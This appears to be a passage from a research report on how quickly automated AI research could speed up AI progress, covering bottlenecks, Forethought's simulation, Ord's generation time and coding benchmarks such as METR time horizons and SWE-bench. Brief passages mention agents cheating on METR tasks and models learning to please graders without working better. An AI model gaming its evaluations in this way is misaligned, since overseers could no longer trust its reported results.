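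He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. He thinks compute would then hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests it could matter sooner, since 1,000 times the labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That would be far more extreme than the tenfold acceleration in the worked case above, which needed only about a 500-fold improvement.

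Companies could settle much of this argument. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### The slowest remaining step

Even with plenty of compute, the steps left to people would limit a lab, as in the ten-week project above. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the work as a whole speeds up by

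1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives the example of AI that does 40% of a project 90 times as fast, which makes the whole project only about 65% faster. If AI does a fraction f of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however fast AI gets. That limit is 10 times if AI does 90% of the work, 20 times at 95% and 40 times at 97.5%, so each doubling of the limit requires AI to take on half of the remaining work.

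The dispute is about which parts of AI research will stay slow once AI speeds up the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats novelty as the part that AI can't speed up, while routine work goes faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from May 2026, lists taste, creativity, bureaucracy and anything else that takes human time. It also distinguishes making the most of an existing approach to AI, which current systems do very well, from inventing a new one, which they have yet to show they can do well.

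Labs might find ways to do without the slow steps, but according to the essay, that takes time too. In the 1990s, Indian drug makers got around the bottlenecks of Western pharmaceutical research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, but they still needed years of experimentation and dealings with regulators to change the industry. Their example gives some reason to doubt Davidson's timescale of days or weeks, though a lab rearranging its own research has fewer outsiders to wait for than a drug company does. The lab would mainly have to decide when to act on results that no person had checked.

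There is little evidence on how long any of these tasks will remain hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues know of no data on which ones will or how much they would limit progress. They cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, but it comes from a model in which AI automates both hardware and software research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) identifies what researchers would have to measure in any field: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

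### Training runs that take months

Automated researchers might write the code for a new model in an hour but still have to wait for the model to train. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, so from then on software would double faster than one such run could finish. A lab on that path would have to find most of its gains without waiting for a new full-size model.

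A lab can limit how much long training runs slow the feedback in several ways. It can keep improving a model after the main training run, or reduce the compute each copy needs, which immediately lets it run more copies as researchers. It can also use better algorithms to shorten training runs. With a fourfold gain in efficiency, for example, a lab could train on twice the effective compute in half the time. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would fit into six months. But only half of the doublings in efficiency would then go into better models, because the rest would go into shortening the runs.

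Eth and Davidson name long training runs and fixed compute as the two main obstacles. They expect both to slow progress but think labs can plausibly work around them. In an early measured case that Whitfill and Wu mention, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements in 2025 that cut a language model's training time by only 1%. Nobody has shown how short a lab could make its training runs without giving up progress.

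### How many researchers can work at once?

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each starts from the result of the one before. Much of research is like this, and *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the usual models leave it out. In the growth equation, doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ whether a lab has ten of them or ten million. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

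Two things limit how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens a series of experiments that must run one after another. The researchers also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. *The Novelty Bottleneck* builds on Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering which says that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to communicate, and a team of 100 has 4,950.

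AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects the number that can work together to rise sharply, then reach a new limit. But copies also share their blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, however.

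The outcome depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the automated workforce, the usual condition for acceleration still applies. If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than the technology under study, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, and the rate may then stop rising. We can't use a high historical r to tell which outcome to expect, because it comes from a period when a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than coordination did.

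Nobody has measured when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period. METR found that agents ran out of improvements after a few thousand dollars, but that result doesn't separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of the problem. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts that date it without this measurement. His objection concerns the number of researchers more than their quality, so it could apply less to a lab whose AI kept getting smarter.

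### Running short of data

Models have learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. Both limits matter less where a computer can check the answers, as it can in much of AI research. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Data shortages would therefore probably slow progress in fields such as biology before they slowed the feedback loop in AI research.

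Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that most past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the filtering of internet text, which looks like a one-time boost, from the practice problems used later in training, which AI could help to produce in quantity. If much of the progress came from filtering, historical estimates of r include gains that labs can't repeat. The evidence is mixed. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of a newer one reported a tenfold gain.

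### Gains that came with scale

Growing compute may explain even more of the past progress than data does. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to perform equally well.

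Together, the modern components made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a leading language model design before the transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements not tested in these experiments, such as better data, still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied model size. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the compute used by leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was projected to improve efficiency by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and data multiplied that by the 3.7 mentioned above, and all the changes that help equally at every scale multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale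 account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

An old invention can thus look like continuing progress, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens whenever labs train larger models, even if nobody invents anything. In one example, a series of increasingly large, newer-type transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

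If compute stopped growing, labs would keep their existing efficiency, but known algorithms would bring no further gains from scale. Labs would also have trouble recognising new algorithms that help only in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs could still look for algorithms suited to today's scale.

The outcome of that search could decide whether AI research keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain Gundlach's team found was about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If a lab with fixed chips managed only 1.5-fold, the return to research in their calibration would fall from about 1 to about 0.4. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research productivity by about 40%, instead of 15%, for acceleration to sustain itself. This is a pessimistic case, since a lab with today's chips is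 in a much better position than one that never had them.

The large-scale figures are also projections, since the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Their record stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and later advances in reinforcement learning. By one estimate, reasoning models brought a gain equal to ten times the training compute.

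### Which obstacles could prevent acceleration?

The table ranks the obstacles by the strength of the evidence that each would hold back an automated lab.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress that depends on growing training compute | Controlled experiments on small models, projected to large ones | Could prevent acceleration |
| Experiment compute | Figures from four companies that support opposite answers | Could prevent lasting acceleration, perhaps after a large burst |
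| Data | Trends in the supply of text, and a dispute about past progress | Delay, or acceleration mainly in fields with checkable answers |
| Tasks that resist automation | Clear that they slow labs now, no data on how long they will | Delay, unless AI can never do some essential task |
| Long training runs | Known length, unmeasured effect on progress | Delay |
| Limits on parallel research | Theory without measurements | Delay, or prevention if coordination improves too slowly |

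Another reason to rank compute first is that a software singularity has to happen without more chips. Waiting for a training run to finish, or for AI to master another task, may only delay the acceleration. But if labs can find neither algorithms that suit the chips they have nor ways to test ideas with less compute, AI progress might still accelerate, but only as fast as companies could build and power new data centres.

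## How far could it go, and would it stay within software?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates how much progress software alone could bring if a lab automated its research and got past the obstacles. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to OpenAI's early reasoning model o3.

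### A simulation with four inputs

The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The program doubles the quality of the software, works out how long the next doubling will take, lowers the returns to research effort (r) a little, and repeats. Forethought ran it many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

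| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the speed of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The figure for the initial jump comes from several rough estimates. Five AI researchers guessed how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and their average answer implies about a tenfold speed-up for software. A simple formula gives a 15-fold speed-up. In it, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share the same chips, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median of eight, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of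 the easiest improvements. The formula treats thought and experiments as fairly good substitutes, so a severe shortage of computing power for experiments would make the jump smaller than 15-fold.

Forethought estimates r by starting from the computer vision figure of 1.4. It doubles that figure because better training also makes AI smarter, then raises it to 4 to include gains made after training. Next, it lowers r to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because hardware stops growing in scale, and to 1.2 to allow for improvements getting harder to find by 2030. Without the first doubling, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak support for acceleration.

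Even at that median, the acceleration is gradual after the initial jump. Forethought assumes software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold jump in the pace of progress cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. The acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, where r has fallen to 1.

The last column compares the results with a lab that makes the initial jump and then keeps a constant pace. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. A lab with a constant pace would need a sixfold jump to make that much progress in one year. The column gives the share of Forethought's range for the initial jump that would be large enough, ignoring the ceiling.

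| Outcome | Chance in the simulation | Chance with a constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or approach the ceiling. The headline probabilities therefore depend heavily on the guessed initial jump. Feedback matters much more over four months. It doubles the chance of three years of progress and makes ten years of progress possible.

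### How much better could software get?

Forethought measures how much software could improve before reaching its limits in tenfold gains in training efficiency. Each gain equals about a year of progress at the recent pace, since effective training compute has been growing about tenfold a year. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 calculations. If training the first AI that could fully automate research took 10^28, software could improve 10,000-fold, or four tenfold gains, by learning as efficiently as people do. Forethought widens this estimate to a range of two to six tenfold gains.

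AI might also learn more efficiently than people. The brain has far too little data for its size by the standards of language models, and correcting that could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Forethought guesses that better learning material could add a factor of 3 to 300, and that freedom from the brain's physical constraints could add 3 to 100. Several smaller gains bring the total to 4 to 14 tenfold gains. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 to avoid counting some gains twice, which puts the ceiling 6 to 16 tenfold gains away.

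Some of these factors have little evidence behind them. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader asked why "fundamental improvements" in the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than 300-fold or three-million-fold. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper, agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would give more weight to very large explosions. But Davidson also pointed out that ten tenfold gains would exceed anything machine learning has achieved so far, and that r could fall below 1 along the way.

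In Forethought's simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software improves toward its ceiling, so the ceiling affects the results long before software gets near it. If the ceiling is farther away, r falls more slowly and the acceleration lasts longer. Real returns might instead collapse early, or stay high until just before the limit. Nobody has good evidence for the range of ceilings, so the simulation is most useful for showing what a reader's own assumptions imply.

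### The time between rounds

The growth equation assumes continuous feedback, in which every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. A real lab benefits from an improvement only after finding it, building it into a system and putting that system to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth could reach infinity in finite time.

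Suppose each round takes a month and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after the fifth month. If ability instead grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity at the end of the first month, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. When each round takes a fixed time, a lab can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite.

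For progress to reach infinity, rounds would have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fitted into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit even though every round is shorter than the last.

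In practice, each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord expects better methods for a model's main training run to take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process to take decades. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these quick gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. A fixed stock of chips can also perform only so many calculations a second, and any algorithm needs some calculations to do useful thinking. Any mathematical model that predicts infinite software quality by a certain date must therefore become inaccurate before then.

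Ord thinks it plausible that growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortens each round of research, and then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth would later level off, possibly well below the limits of intelligence, because of the data, the hardware, the type of algorithm or some weakness in the AI that started the process. Progress could still be fast. If automation only made it ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

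Generation time is also a problem for Forethought's simulation. At the median, software doubles in 11 days, but a large training run takes months. Forethought tested a version in which the lab uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, halving the length of a run whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results barely changed, with a 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one year and a 19% chance of fitting in ten. But this version sets no minimum length for a training run, so it leaves out the limit that Ord considers most likely to end the acceleration.

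Companies could report their generation times, as Ord suggests, which would be useful alongside measures of ability. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, points out that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be startling, but Ord says it would not show that the process was heading for infinity.

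In an interview recorded in July, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical about speed. It predicts that progress will look closer to linear in hindsight, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. This prediction is about how well labs can combine many improvements, so it could hold even if AI became excellent at each separate task.

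### Narrow and broad capabilities

Software could improve explosively without everything else doing the same. Ord gives the example of an AI with unlimited effective compute, which might still do poorly in fields where a computer can't rate the quality of the AI's work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so that research could accelerate while AI improved slowly at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

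How fast broad capabilities improve depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them. Suppose half does now, so when algorithms improve by 4% a month, broad capabilities improve by 2%. If automated research sets off a software explosion in which algorithms improve by 12% a month, but only a tenth of that gain carries over, broad capabilities improve by 1.2% a month, which is slower than before.

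There is little sign of such a decline so far. Cunningham and colleagues report a steady relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index over many orders of magnitude. This is only modestly reassuring, because the index is built from benchmarks, and tasks that are easy to score are more likely to become benchmarks.

The division is deliberately crude. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could cover many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and most coding. It would certainly affect the economy, but very unevenly. It could also hold back AI research, if agents kept finding measurable efficiency gains but not the major breakthroughs that would let models learn quickly in unfamiliar settings.

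### Why checking matters

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Programmers can write tests for code, and a proof checker can check every step of a formal proof. No person has to judge each attempt, so a lab can give the model more practice by using more computing power.

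Biology gives slower and noisier feedback. A prediction about a cell may take weeks to test, and an experiment may fail because of faulty equipment even if the idea is right. Management is harder still, because the results of a reorganisation may take years to appear, other events affect them, and nobody can rerun the same company with a different decision. An AI lab can ask people to grade the model's answers, but their time is expensive, and the model may learn to write plans that please the graders without working any better. Much of what a good manager or laboratory technician knows has also never been written down, so the model can't learn it from text.

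Mathematics shows how far AI can go where checking is easy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The communities that maintain the Lean proof language and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, according to their report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

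These results are strong evidence that AI can go far beyond routine work in a field other than AI research. They are also evidence that AI can make progress in ways other than searching for lucky examples. In djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A proof checker can't be used to choose an approach, so somebody has to pick promising ideas long before there is anything to check. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

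But mathematics is almost the ideal case for automatic checking. The problems had precise statements, and a correct proof was enough to settle them without a laboratory or a customer. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean communities' report, but mathematicians could trust it because a computer had checked every step. An equally long argument that a new drug works would still have to be tested in a clinical trial. The proofs are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do where feedback is slow or ambiguous, although they make it harder to argue that AI lacks the reasoning ability.

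### How the gains could spread

Some skills that AI learns from code and mathematics should be useful elsewhere. Breaking a long task into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another method all matter in accounting and engineering too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* leaves open how far advances in AI research would lead to broader abilities. General skills would probably help most where the AI already has the relevant facts, and least where success depends on local knowledge or other people.

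Faster AI research could also produce better learning algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. This would matter a great deal in biology, where experiments are too slow to supply 100,000 examples but a single laboratory might supply 50. If such an algorithm exists and a narrow system can find it, acceleration seems unlikely to stay confined to software for long.

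A more direct route is for AI researchers to build training tasks for other fields. They could create company accounts, hide errors in them and score another AI on how many it finds. That turns part of accounting into a problem a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments. The method is less promising for management, because a simulated company is useful for training only if its employees and customers behave like real ones. Somebody would have to check the simulation against real companies, which would bring back the slow feedback it was meant to replace.

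At least one company plans to move outward from software in this way. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean and three colleagues are leaving Google to found Discovery Loop. The start-up intends to run thousands of automated experiments, first to improve its own algorithms and then in chips, biology and materials. This is only a plan so far, but the order makes sense because experiments on algorithms are the quickest to run.

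Use in the wider economy is another imperfect guide to what AI can do. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Companies can be slow to adopt a tool that works, so AI may have been more capable than this result suggests. Even a rapid gain in broad capabilities could therefore take time to show up in economic output.

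How long the acceleration lasts would also depend on whether the gains spread beyond software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as one of three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. Broad capabilities would let AI companies earn more and buy more chips and data, while AI that was good at engineering could help improve the chips. If AI improved only in narrow areas such as coding and mathematics, these slower loops would help less, although sales of that work alone might still pay for a great deal of hardware.

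## What do coding benchmarks show, and what do they miss?

Most of the public evidence that AI is getting better at AI research comes from coding tests, which a computer can score cheaply. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. It is appealing because it converts a benchmark score into hours of human work, which are easy to picture.

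### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. In the original study, they earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

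AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P is the chance that the model completes the task.
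- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would have solved at most about two thirds of them.

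The people METR times are also new to each project, like freelance contractors. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate the time needed by someone who already knows the code. A 12-hour task on its scale may therefore take an experienced employee much less than 12 hours.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised many of the estimates with a larger set of tasks. The table uses the revised figures where they exist. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

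| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
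| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so the test could not show which of the two models was better. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. A model that passes almost every task also leaves very few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

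METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons still double about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The human times for the new, longer tasks are again estimates (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so a "week" in late 2026 is a less certain measurement than an "hour" was in early 2025.

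Even so, the growth has been faster than people who follow it closely expected. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she no longer thought 24 hours very plausible. She now guessed more than 100 hours, although she doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would take the horizon to just under 80 hours by the end of December.

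### How much the date depends on the trend

METR's revised data give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The choice of starting year makes little difference to a forecast for next month but a large difference to one for a few years from now.

If the horizon starts at 40 hours in mid-September 2026, it must grow 50-fold, or double about 5.6 times, to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. If it doubles every 196 days, that would take 1,106 days, until September 2029. If it doubles every 89 days, it would take 502 days, until the end of January 2028, 20 months sooner. The latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives May 2028.

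Errors in the starting point matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that a systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date above by about three and a half months on the fast trend or eight months on the slow one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that doubles the estimated length of every task also doubles every model's measured horizon, which leaves the slope unchanged. The slope could still be biased if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent growth would look slower than it was.

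Anyone who extrapolates the faster trend for years needs to explain it first. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, attributes the speedup to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep multiplying the compute for this training once it takes up a sizable share of the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that the slowdown had not yet begun.

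Part of the speed-up may also come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that starts in 2024 includes some of the easier doublings. This can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

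The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR moved to the larger set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the AI models were the same. Forecasts based on time horizons inherit these problems, and they must also assume what task length would amount to full automation.

### Half the time, or four times in five

A tool that fails half the time is useless for some jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

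These two points determine the curve, with a k of about 0.8. Extending it puts GPT-5's 90% horizon at about nine minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. The 99% figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. If a test exposes failures with little effort, a lab can discard them and try again, so even an unreliable agent is worth running. If nobody checks, errors accumulate, and an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only 11% of the time.

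METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, since its 80% horizon fell on the straight line through earlier models while its 50% horizon jumped well above the trend. The interval for the 50% estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so noise is enough to explain the jump, and one commenter linked to a METR researcher who suspected noise was the cause. Reliability may instead have lagged behind ability.

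### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

Before time horizons became the usual measure, the standard test of AI coding was SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source projects. The model receives the code as it was before a bug was fixed, along with the bug report, and writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, the patch must pass tests that the original code failed, without breaking tests that it already passed. Most companies report results on SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 bugs from 12 projects. People screened these bugs for unfair tests.

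According to Anthropic, models' scores on the benchmark rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, so a model could have little room left to improve at a score well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier because of contamination and the design of its tests (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

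Contamination means a benchmark's answers have got into a model's training data. SWE-bench's bugs and the patches that fixed them are public, so a model that appears to work out a fix may be partly reproducing one it was trained on. METR's suite is partly protected because METR keeps many of its tasks private and won't run them through a provider that retains the data.

No single test has replaced SWE-bench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with results on a group of benchmarks that includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. The model came close to the maximum score on others in the group, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. Benchmark makers now have to replace tests almost as fast as they can write them, so it is hard to follow any one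 score for long.

### Making training code run faster

A benchmark can avoid saturation if its score has no upper limit. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

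This is closer to AI research than fixing bugs is, and the models can be compared fairly because they all started from the same code. But Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. A company's own training code has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's improvements, mentioned earlier, cut the training time of a Google model by 1%.

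The human figure also covers only a day's work or less. The comparison shows that Claude now does far better than a researcher does in an afternoon, but not how far a team of specialists would get in a month.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test. The most direct evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 bugs as if deciding whether to accept them. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

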